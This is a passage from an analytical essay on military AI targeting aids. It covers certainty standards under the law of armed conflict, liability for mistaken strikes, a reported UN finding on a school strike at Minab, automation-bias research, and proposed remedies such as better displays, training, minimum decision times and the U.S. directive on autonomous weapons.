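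A third view is that the required certainty varies with the stakes. The 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on civilians who take part in fighting accepts that attackers need only the certainty they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. Relevant factors include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to civilians. A reasonable commander would consider the same factors, so this view overlaps with the previous one.

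Taken too literally, the third view would undermine the presumption of civilian status. Suppose that the car carries two people, that a car bomb would kill ten soldiers, and that the commander simply counts lives. By the earlier formula for the decision threshold, attacking is the better choice when the probability that the car is hostile exceeds 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or about 17 percent. The commander could then attack a car that was probably civilian, although article 50 requires treating people as civilians in case of doubt. A standard that varies with the stakes therefore also needs a minimum level of certainty that high stakes can't lower.

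### The 80 percent vehicle under each standard

Suppose an operator has a calibrated hostility score of 80 percent, ten seconds to decide and no other useful evidence. A standard of near certainty forbids the attack. Under the reasonable commander test, the attack's lawfulness is arguable and depends heavily on why there were only ten seconds. If the standard varies with the stakes, 80 percent is enough when a wrong attack is less than four times as bad as a missed enemy, provided that 80 percent also meets the standard's minimum.

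More time makes an immediate attack harder to justify, because more checks become feasible. Suppose the operator has two minutes and can fire a warning flare, and that 90 percent of harmless drivers stop when they see it but only 10 percent of hostile ones do. Of 100 vehicles scored at 80 percent, 72 hostile and 2 harmless ones will drive on. A vehicle that ignores the flare therefore has a 97 percent chance (72 ÷ 74) of being hostile. Firing only at vehicles that drive on reduces wrong attacks from 20 to 2. The other eight hostile vehicles stop, and guards can deal with them at a distance. If the flare works this well, an operator who has two minutes and fires without using it has probably failed to do everything feasible.

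Suppose that only one vehicle in 20 on the road is hostile, and that the army calibrated the score in a place where half were. As calculated earlier, the true probability that the vehicle is hostile falls to 17 percent if nothing else has changed, though the screen still shows 80. Even a vehicle that ignores the flare is then only 65 percent likely to be hostile. An operator who was never told about the problem may reasonably trust the screen. The officers who moved the system have a weaker excuse, because they could have found out how many civilians used the road.

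| Facts | Chance that the vehicle is hostile | Near certainty (95 percent) | Reasonable commander | Varies with the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds, no other evidence | 80% | Forbidden | Arguable | Allowed if a wrong attack is less than 4 times as bad as a missed enemy |
| Two minutes, flare not used | 80% | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Hard to justify, because waiting costs little |
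| Two minutes, flare ignored | 97% | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed if a wrong attack is less than 36 times as bad |
| One vehicle in 20 hostile, ten seconds | 17% | Forbidden | Forbidden if the commander should have known | Forbidden if there is any sensible minimum |

If the example is moved to a town, the vehicle is less likely to be hostile because more of the traffic is civilian, and an attack could also harm bystanders. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) sets out the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Attacking a vehicle beside a crowded bus stop may therefore be unlawful even if the vehicle is certainly hostile.

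The proportionality rule has no formula either. Dorsey worries that software will reduce the assessment to arithmetic, and sees this as part of a longer trend that includes preset cut-off values for civilian casualties. A hostility score does not account for bystanders, so it could worsen the problem if a commander treats a high score as enough to justify an attack.

### Honest mistakes, carelessness and accepted error

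Misreading a score doesn't by itself make an attack unlawful. Suppose dust hides the vehicle, the operator has no other evidence, and a reasonable commander who understood the score correctly would have let the weapon fire. An operator who reads "80 percent" as "certain" makes the same decision for a worse reason. Even if the attack kills a family in the vehicle, it was probably lawful under the reasonable commander test.

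The misreading matters legally when it changes what the operator does. An operator who is sure that the vehicle is hostile may not look at a clear camera picture, or may fire at once when there is time for a flare. Either mistake is careless and probably breaches the duty to verify. An attacker who skips an easy check breaches that duty even if the vehicle turns out to be full of explosives.

A commander who knows and accepts the error rate is in a different position from an operator who misunderstands it, because over enough attacks the commander can be practically certain of killing some people by mistake. The Israeli army reportedly approved the use of Lavender after finding that about 10 percent of the sampled names were wrong.

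Knowing that some attacks will be mistaken can't be unlawful in itself, because every army knows this, with or without software. The stronger objection is that the rules on doubt and verification apply to each target separately, so a low overall error rate doesn't excuse an attack on a particular person when there were signs that he was a civilian and time to check. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, the 20-second reviews are harder to defend than the error rate, because the raw intelligence was available and reviewers weren't required to look at it.

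### Who can be held responsible

An unlawful attack is not necessarily a war crime, which usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) discusses a case very similar to the vehicle at the base, in which an armed drone on patrol misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle. In one version the operator approves the attack, and in the other the operator could override it but doesn't. It isn't settled whether an operator who fails to use a veto is "directing an attack", but Coco assumes so for the sake of argument.

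Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, most crimes require intent and knowledge. Judges at the court have interpreted knowledge as near certainty. To be guilty of intentionally attacking civilians, the operator would have to know that the people in the car were civilians and mean to attack them. An operator who believes there is a 20 percent chance that they are civilians falls far short of that knowledge.

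This leaves a wide range of attacks that may be unlawful without being crimes under the statute. If attacking requires 95 percent certainty that the target is hostile, and guilt requires 95 percent certainty that it is civilian, then an attack on a target with a 5 to 95 percent chance of being hostile would be unlawful but not a crime under the statute.

Coco explains that an honest mistake about the facts can also be a defence, even if it is unreasonable. A court may treat a wildly unreasonable belief as evidence that the operator is lying. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that "wilful blindness" (suspecting the truth and deliberately not checking) should count as knowledge. When Coco wrote, the court had not adopted this idea, and Coco doubts that it would be enough to prove intent.

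Other courts have applied a broader standard that includes recklessness, meaning that a person accepts the possibility of a wrongful result without being certain of it. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I takes this approach, and the Yugoslavia tribunal followed it. National laws could go further and punish negligence, which doesn't require the person to have noticed the risk. The table applies these standards to four operators, assuming that failing to veto an attack counts as directing it.

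| The operator | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably believes that the vehicle is hostile | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Carelessly reads 80 percent as certain | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Understands the 20 percent risk and accepts it without good reason | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty | Possibly guilty |
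| Sees that the car is civilian and lets the attack go ahead | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |

The second and third rows show an awkward result of the recklessness standard. An operator who misreads the score has a better defence than one who understands it, because the first never noticed the risk. An army could even protect its operators from liability by replacing "80 percent" on the screen with "hostile". Coco suggests that lawmakers consider negligence, or liability without any guilty state of mind, for crimes committed with such weapons, perhaps with lighter sentences, which would remove the advantage of not noticing. Coco also cites early research suggesting that people who expect to answer for their decisions show less automation bias, though later reviewers have questioned this.

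Prosecuting the commander instead is not much easier. Commanders can be responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but on the usual view a subordinate must first have committed one. A weapon is not a subordinate in this sense, and an operator who made an honest mistake may not have committed a crime. Coco describes a minority proposal to hold commanders responsible for the prohibited act itself, whether or not anyone else was guilty, but notes that no court had accepted it. A commander who personally orders an unlawful attack can be prosecuted directly, but the prosecutor must then prove the commander's own intent and knowledge.

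State responsibility avoids many of these difficulties because nobody has to prove that a particular person committed a crime. A state can therefore be liable for failures spread among engineers, intelligence staff and operators. Under article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. Lawyers still disagree about whether a state breaks the rule of distinction when its soldiers make a reasonable mistake. States also sometimes pay without accepting legal responsibility, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655.

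### The UN mission's finding on Minab

In its September 2026 report, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack when it struck the school at Minab. The finding was based on recklessness. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to update the targeting database and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence", and that the United States had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

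The mission also found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, found no evidence of military use. The mission said that American forces had relied on inadequately checked intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Bloomberg investigation described an outdated database entry instead. Both accounts could be true. Although a reported commander would have given staff a reason to attack the site, it would not have justified skipping verification.

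Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission found intent to strike a civilian target. But the passage it quotes says only that the repeated hits showed the school was "the intended point of impact". That rules out a stray missile, but it doesn't show that the people who chose the building knew it was a school.

The finding on verification is stronger than the finding on recklessness. Satellite pictures had shown the school for years, and the attack was planned in advance, so checking the target was feasible. Recklessness requires evidence that somebody recognised the risk and accepted it. The mission cited public statements in which President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed limits on the use of force. Those statements are evidence of the leaders' attitudes, but they don't establish what the staff who approved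 this target believed.

Overtrust could help the defence. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If those staff sincerely believed it would, they may not have been aware of a substantial risk, and their failure looks more like negligence than recklessness. A prosecutor would then have to look for someone more senior who knew that the software made no such check.

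The legal label is also open to question. Additional Protocol I defines indiscriminate attacks to include those not directed at a specific military objective. The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so some lawyers might call this a failure of precaution instead. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the finding as a reckless failure to verify the target and thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

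"Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than the one for a criminal conviction. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information, and this secrecy makes it hard to establish what anyone knew. The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the White House dismissed the human rights body behind the report as "spouting unserious nonsense". In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues more generally that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public the quick, clear verdicts it wants after an attack kills civilians.

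### Whether people would judge targets better

If the law requires reasonable care, it matters how well soldiers identify targets without a score. The international lawyer Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and keeps calm. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to follow the law of war better than people do.

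Part of the argument is that identifying a lawful target requires less insight into other people's minds than critics suppose. A soldier in uniform is generally a lawful target whatever he is thinking. Someone who raises his hands to surrender is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick. In both cases the attacker has to recognise clothing or a gesture, and software may learn to do that well.

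Heller accepts that some cases require an understanding of people. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother running after children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A rested, calm soldier might understand the scene, but Heller asks how a recruit would do after 36 hours without sleep, in the middle of a battle, having recently watched a friend die. He also cites an experiment by Kevin Fleming and colleagues in which American military cadets had to decide quickly whether a man was holding a gun or a harmless object. The cadets made more mistaken decisions to shoot after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

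This is a good reply to anyone who would simply switch off the score and trust the guard, but it is less convincing as a prediction about weapons. One of Heller's examples of accurate software sorts photographs of consumer products with about 95 percent accuracy, and the vehicle-recognition experiments described earlier show how far accuracy can fall in an unfamiliar scene. Heller's evidence also counts against human supervision, since the operator with a veto may be just as tired and prejudiced as the recruit.

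In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons make fewer errors than people and follow the rules on attacks better. Better compliance would therefore answer the critics' fifth claim but not this objection.

### More lawful attacks

Shereshevsky and Shany contend that decision-support systems, by producing targets faster, could greatly increase destruction even if every attack is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't require them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find enough targets, and the software weakens that last limit.

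As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. If an army attacked every target and each attack killed one bystander on average, the yearly toll would be 100 with the human-led process and 18,250 with the AI system. The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately and sets no limit on the total, so each death might still be proportionate to the value of the target.

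Mistakes would also increase. If people misidentified 10 percent of their targets and the software only 1 percent, the number of wrong targets would still rise from 10 to about 183 a year. An army could truthfully report that its software had made each attack more accurate, even though the army was killing many more civilians by mistake.

Shereshevsky describes this argument as theoretical and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software. Without it, they might attack as many targets as their staff could find. An army could also use the software's longer target list to choose targets with fewer civilians nearby. As one response, he and Shany consider a stricter proportionality rule for attacks that rely on decision-support systems. Such attacks could be presumed unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allowed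 only on high-value targets. He acknowledges that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that the rule might encourage the defending side to place more of its forces among civilians.

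## Displays, training, delays and rules meant to prevent the error

Proposals for preventing these errors range from redesigning the operator's screen to writing an international treaty. Researchers have tested screen designs the most. Legislators and diplomats are now debating other remedies, such as a minimum decision time, that have had almost no direct testing.

### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

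An operator who doesn't know how often a system is right can't judge how far to rely on it. Telling operators this rate addresses the critics' first two claims, that the score is not the probability the operator needs and that the operator reads it as certain.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 participants decide whether to shoot at targets in a combat simulation, sometimes with an aid that queried each target's transponder. The aid identified friends whose transponders worked and labelled every other target "unknown", whether it was an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The researchers varied the share of "unknown" targets that were enemies, and told half of the participants what that share was.

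A soldier needs to know what share of "unknown" targets are enemies to combine the aid's answer with what he sees. Suppose he glimpses camouflage that is three times as common on friends as on enemies. If 80 percent of "unknown" targets are enemies, the glimpse lowers the odds that this one is an enemy from 4:1 to 4:3, a 57 percent chance. If only two thirds are enemies, it lowers the odds from 2:1 to 2:3, a 40 percent chance, and he should be much more reluctant to shoot than in the first case.

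Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately when it changed. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that students who saw predictive values made fewer needless checks.

The best objection to disclosure is that the researchers knew the true figure because they had set it, while an army knows only what it measured in a trial. In the earlier example, an 80 percent score from a trial could mean 17 percent on a quieter road. An operator who firmly believes a wrong figure may do worse than one who has no figure. Disclosure therefore helps only if somebody keeps measuring and the operator knows where the figure came from.

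### Showing doubt on the screen

A briefing before the patrol gives one figure for the whole day, whereas a display can change with each target. In *Beyond Identity* (2011), Heather Neyedli, Justin Hollands and Greg Jamieson compared four displays that showed the target's likely identity and the system's reliability. Some used a pie chart and others a "random mesh", a patch of mixed colours. The displays also differed in whether they showed the two pieces of information in one graphic or in two.

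People relied on the aid more appropriately when a single graphic showed both its identification and its reliability. They also told friends from enemies better with the mesh display than with the pie display. In a second experiment, where people saw still scenes only briefly, this improvement appeared only when the aid's reliability was lower, which is useful because an operator then has more errors to catch.

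A mesh may work because it shows doubt in the picture itself, so operators don't have to work it out by subtracting a number from 100. But Gardony and colleagues' rows of dots also made doubt visible, and soldiers using them may have become less careful about distant figures. Because one graphic format may not work like another, an army would have to test its own display on its own operators.

Where a display puts information matters as well as the format. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* describes a tactical-map experiment in which printed labels worked better than dots that users had to hover over, probably because users could skip the hovering. The simulation paused at decision points to question the users, so the study doesn't show what they would have read in ten seconds while the action continued.

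Graded alarms help the operator decide which alerts to check. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while monitoring a set of numbers for a signal. An alarm indicated in colour or by synthetic voice how likely a signal was. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention better and did not necessarily add to their workload.

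The gain could be large if the grades are informative. In the earlier example, half of the vehicles scored at 80 percent are really 65 percent likely to be hostile and the other half 95 percent. Of 100 such vehicles, 20 are harmless, and 17 or 18 of those have the lower grade. If the operator has time to check only 50 alerts and catches half of the errors among them, checking only the vehicles with the lower grade stops almost 9 wrong attacks, compared with 5 when alerts are chosen at random.

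The drawback of a graded alarm is that the operator approves everything in the higher grade, including two or three harmless vehicles. Grading also doesn't help when the software makes an error with high confidence. If the system gives a school bus a hostility score of 95 percent, a graded alarm directs the operator's attention elsewhere.

### Why a precise number can attract trust

Showing the most exact probability available may lead operators to trust it too much. In *Show Me the Numbers* (2014), Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer found that people take a precise estimate as a sign that whoever gave it is confident. An operator who sees "80.3 percent" on a screen could similarly assume that someone measured the probability that closely.

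Usually nobody has tested a hostility score thoroughly enough to justify showing a decimal place. If engineers tested 50 vehicles with scores near 80 and found that 40 were hostile, the true share could plausibly be anything from about 67 to 89 percent. The decimal place therefore adds nothing, and the difference between 80 and 83 adds little or nothing.

A score also gives the operator a number to read in place of the evidence behind it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* imagines a naval officer whose console shows a boat with a 94 percent confidence score. She has time to read the score but not to ask whether the radio signal the software detected came from the boat in the picture. The advocacy group invented this scene, but it illustrates a real weakness of single scores, which combine several judgments without showing which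 of them is doubtful.

A rounded count, such as "about 20 in 100 vehicles like this were harmless", might be a better way to show the score than a word, which would bring back the ambiguity that Kent found in "serious possibility". The display could also warn when conditions differ from the trial. Nobody seems to have tested that wording on people who supervise weapons.

### Explaining the machine's reasons

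Explanations address the third claim, that operators defer to the machine even when other evidence contradicts it. If the screen shows that the software flagged a vehicle for its speed and covered cargo, an operator who knows the bakery van can see that neither reason is much evidence of hostility.

Experiments outside the military have been discouraging. Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Students studied by Dzindolet and colleagues had reacted in much the same way two decades earlier.

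*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested designs that interrupt easy agreement with an AI, such as requiring people to decide before seeing its advice or making them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. That matters to an army that has to persuade tired soldiers to use the system as designed.

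The operator at the base could in principle see the camera picture for three seconds before the score appears. That would use three of the ten seconds, and the operator might need the alert to know which vehicle to look at. The design makes much more sense for people reviewing a list of names, because no vehicle is approaching and the delay only takes up staff time.

### Making operators answer for mistakes

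Holding operators accountable is also meant to reduce their deference to automated aids. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat-identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Among students who were not held accountable, those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors. Accountable students did not, apparently because they compensated for the aid's weakness.

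Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not reduce these errors.

The main objection is that in war a missed car bomb is obvious to everyone, while a mistaken attack may never be discovered. Suppose an operator considers a wrong attack nine times as bad as a missed enemy, and so should allow an attack only if the target is at least 90 percent likely to be hostile. If superiors discover every missed enemy but only one wrong attack in five, the expected blame for a wrong attack is only 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 times that for a missed enemy. The threshold that minimises blame is then 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or 64 percent. An operator who cares mainly about blame will let the weapon fire at a target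 that is 80 percent likely to be hostile, even though, by the same operator's own values, the attack should be stopped.

Accountability would therefore have to include a serious effort to find out who was killed. The American system for doing that has weakened. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that a review by the Pentagon's inspector general, released in May, found that the civilian-harm programme had lost staff, funding for its data platform had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

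### Training people in probability and failure

Training could address misread scores, overtrust and slow checking at once, which explains why it is popular in policy documents. The evidence is strongest for a narrow skill, reasoning about base rates. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared two computer tutorials. One taught people to put percentages into Bayes' rule, and the other taught them to turn percentages into counts, as in the earlier table of 1,000 vehicles. People who learned to use counts improved more at first and kept the skill better.

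An operator with this training would know to ask how many vehicles on the road are hostile, but the training can't provide the answer, and ten seconds is too short to work it out. The training would probably be more useful to the commander who chooses the score at which the weapon fires.

A second kind of training exposes people to the machine's failures. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this for *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), with people using an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although this did not eliminate complacency. Armies could do the same in simulators, but they would need to show failures at a realistic rate, because operators who see the system fail in half the drills may learn to ignore it.

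The West Point cadets' lower error rate doesn't prove that training works, since nobody assigned anyone to training at random.

American policy calls for more training. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave officials 120 days to develop an AI curriculum for national security staff. At a congressional hearing in September, Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, asked for specialised training for people who work with targeting systems, according to Military Times. A general course on AI may not help, because knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in Kahn and colleagues' model.

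### A minimum of five seconds

These measures are little use to an operator who has no time to look. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The proposal addresses the fourth claim, that operators can't use their veto effectively when they have too little time. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress.

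The group would exempt urgent defence from the rule. Its examples include Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rockets and missiles within milliseconds, and guns that shoot down artillery shells. The rule would apply by default to attacks on people and on "platforms" such as vehicles, ships and aircraft.

The exemption makes the proposal practical, but it depends on correct identification. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so a rule exempting attacks on incoming missiles would have exempted that attack too.

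The group bases its figure mainly on research about drivers who take over from an automated car. It states that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a scene, and that extra time helps less after about seven. Its main source is *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), in which 34 people watched animated motorway scenes lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, then were asked to place the surrounding cars on a plan and say how fast each was moving.

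People reproduced the positions better after longer videos, up to somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, and their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The study doesn't directly test the proposed 5-second minimum because none of the videos lasted 5 seconds, but its results suggest that watching for longer than 7 seconds helps substantially. The table adds results from other driving studies that Lu and colleagues cite.

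| Time available or taken | What drivers or viewers could do |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Look away from another task after a warning |
| 1.5 seconds | Put their hands on the wheel |
| About 3 seconds | Look at a mirror |
| 5 seconds | Handle a hazard considerably more safely than with 2 seconds |
| 8 seconds | Detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as drivers already in control |
| 7 to 12 seconds | Reproduce the positions of nearby cars about as well as they ever would |
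| 20 seconds or more | Judge the cars' relative speeds |

So five seconds is enough to react quickly to something visible. The operator's task is closer to a driver's task of spotting a hidden pedestrian, because the sign that an attack is wrong may be a small detail. Speed matters too, since a car slowing down for the gate looks different from one accelerating towards it. The operator may also be seeing this vehicle for the first time, whereas drivers know what a road should look like.

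In the earlier breakdown of the veto, the operator took four seconds to notice the alert and recover the context, and one second to stop the attack. A five-second window would leave no time for checking. An operator already watching the right camera would have some time to check, perhaps enough to recognise a school bus.

Americans for Responsible Innovation admits that its proposed five-second minimum might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. It says the crew had less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry put the time at about one minute. The group argues in its paper that an operator can't process and override a recommendation when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less, and by that reasoning five seconds would also be too short. If the crew had a minute, a five-second minimum would have made no difference.

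Its argument against a longer minimum wait is also weak. It cites research in which soldiers identified targets less well when reports of friendly positions were about ten seconds old. That research shows the harm of stale information, but an operator who watches a live picture for ten seconds has more recent information at the end of the wait than at the start.

The rule's most serious weakness is that a weapon could meet the five-second requirement by waiting and then firing unless somebody objected. The group says the rule would make human approval the normal arrangement, but a delay doesn't ensure approval, and the system at the base already waits ten seconds.

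The group's best reply is that five seconds is a minimum, and commanders can require a longer delay where many civilians are present. A longer delay is easier to allow when the target is slow. A car driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in five seconds, so the base could gain another five seconds by starting the countdown 70 metres farther out. The camera picture would be somewhat worse at that distance, which is a reason to also add barriers that slow the car.

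### Settling the decision in advance

Santoro's Modern War Institute essay accepts that last-second review will often fail, and proposes setting the balance between wrong attacks and missed threats in advance. This addresses the first claim directly and makes the fourth less important, because a weak veto does less harm if the weapon rarely selects the wrong vehicle.

Besides setting the score at which the weapon fires, commanders can restrict it to certain kinds of target, certain hours or a fenced area. Restricting the area can be very effective. On the road where one vehicle in 20 is hostile, a score of 80 percent from the original trial meant a 17 percent chance that the vehicle was hostile. Suppose a fence and warning signs keep out 95 percent of harmless vehicles but no hostile ones. There is then about one harmless vehicle inside the fence for every hostile one, instead of 19, and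 the same score from the same software means about an 81 percent chance. The plan could still fail if hostile drivers were rare enough or a lost family strayed inside, but the error rate is far lower.

Developers can also record where a system works. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that every military AI system come with a document listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. If the people who moved the 80 percent system to the quieter road had read such a document, they might have recalibrated the system. But developers can't anticipate every road, and a commander under attack may use the system anyway.

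Santoro's other safeguard, watching for system-wide failure, can be slow. Suppose the share of a system's attacks that are on hostile vehicles drops from 80 to 60 percent without anyone knowing. A commander who suspends the system after five or more wrong attacks in ten would suspend a healthy system only 3 percent of the time, but would catch the failing one only 37 percent of the time. Ten attacks by the failing system would include an average of four on harmless vehicles. These figures assume that somebody learns whether each attacked vehicle was hostile. Testing the system with known civilian vehicles would reveal the problem with much less harm.

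Safeguards built into the controls can fail if operators misunderstand them. After the Tornado shootdown, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire until a person took a deliberate step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which draws on the work of the Army psychologist John Hawley, the officer in charge during the second shootdown ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation. The order automatically started an attack, and the officer either didn't know it would or had forgotten. This account is hard to reconcile with the AI Incident Database's entry, which describes a person approving the shot, unless the order itself counts as approval.

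Design-level control also spreads responsibility. Santoro would hold engineers, buyers and commanders to the distinctions that military law already draws between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. That is sensible in principle, but it would still be difficult to prove what any one of them knew.

### The American directive and what it leaves out

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets requirements for testing, operator controls and displays. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

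The phrase has no fixed meaning. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. Flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town. But an operator with a blurred picture and ten seconds to veto might meet the standard, and the directive has no test for deciding whether they do.

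Weapons like the one at the base may get a lighter review. The directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but it exempts supervised systems that defend occupied bases against urgent attacks by "materiel" targets. The exemption clearly covers defense against rockets, but it is debatable whether it covers defense against a car with people inside.

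The White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On 16 September, Military Times still described the 2023 version as the one in force.

Critics mainly complain that the directive covers weapons but not the software that recommends targets. A system like Maven can shape an attack long before anyone aims a weapon, and Just Security argues that rules focused on the weapon will suit this arrangement less and less. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat the chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. At the September hearing, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told legislators that an approval button alone doesn't demonstrate control.

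The complaint is fair, because the best-documented cases of hurried review involve recommendations. But extending the directive would do little if "appropriate" stayed undefined. Defining the covered systems broadly could also subject maps and message systems to a review meant for weapons, and officials might then treat the review as a formality.

Other guidance covers such software but is weaker. A 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six principles for responsible AI. In the watchdog survey that KJZZ reported, four of ten officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with those principles. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.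 NDTV reports that the doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

Congress may go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require autonomous weapons and military AI to have a way for people to intervene, adequate monitoring data for operators, and records of how the system selected each target. It would also require the Pentagon to keep a central record of failures and near misses.

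Those records could be more valuable than another statement about human judgment, because they would show how often scores are wrong and how often operators notice. But the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the systems work, faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a final bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

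### International commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It applies to military AI in general, so it covers the recommendation software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Under its training clause, people who use or approve military AI should understand its limits well enough to make sound judgments in context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

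The clause addresses the right problem but sets no standard. An army could comply with a one-hour lecture or with months of simulator drills. The declaration isn't legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states follow it. The clause also mentions only one kind of error, trusting the system too much. Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* trusted intelligence from software less than intelligence from analysts, and the Vincennes crew ignored correct data on their own screens. Training that taught operators only to be suspicious of the system could make such mistakes more common.

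Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. In its drafts, the expert group has called for training, measures to reduce automation bias among operators, and limits on target types, duration and area. Those limits resemble Santoro's approach, and inspectors or courts could check them more easily than an operator's state of mind.

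States still disagree about the basic standard. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia was not among them. NATO's principles instead use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies how many seconds an operator needs or what evidence must be on the screen.

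In November 2026, governments in Geneva decided to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia have resisted making such rules binding. The rules may well apply to the system at the base but not to software like Lavender and Maven, because people approve that software's recommendations.
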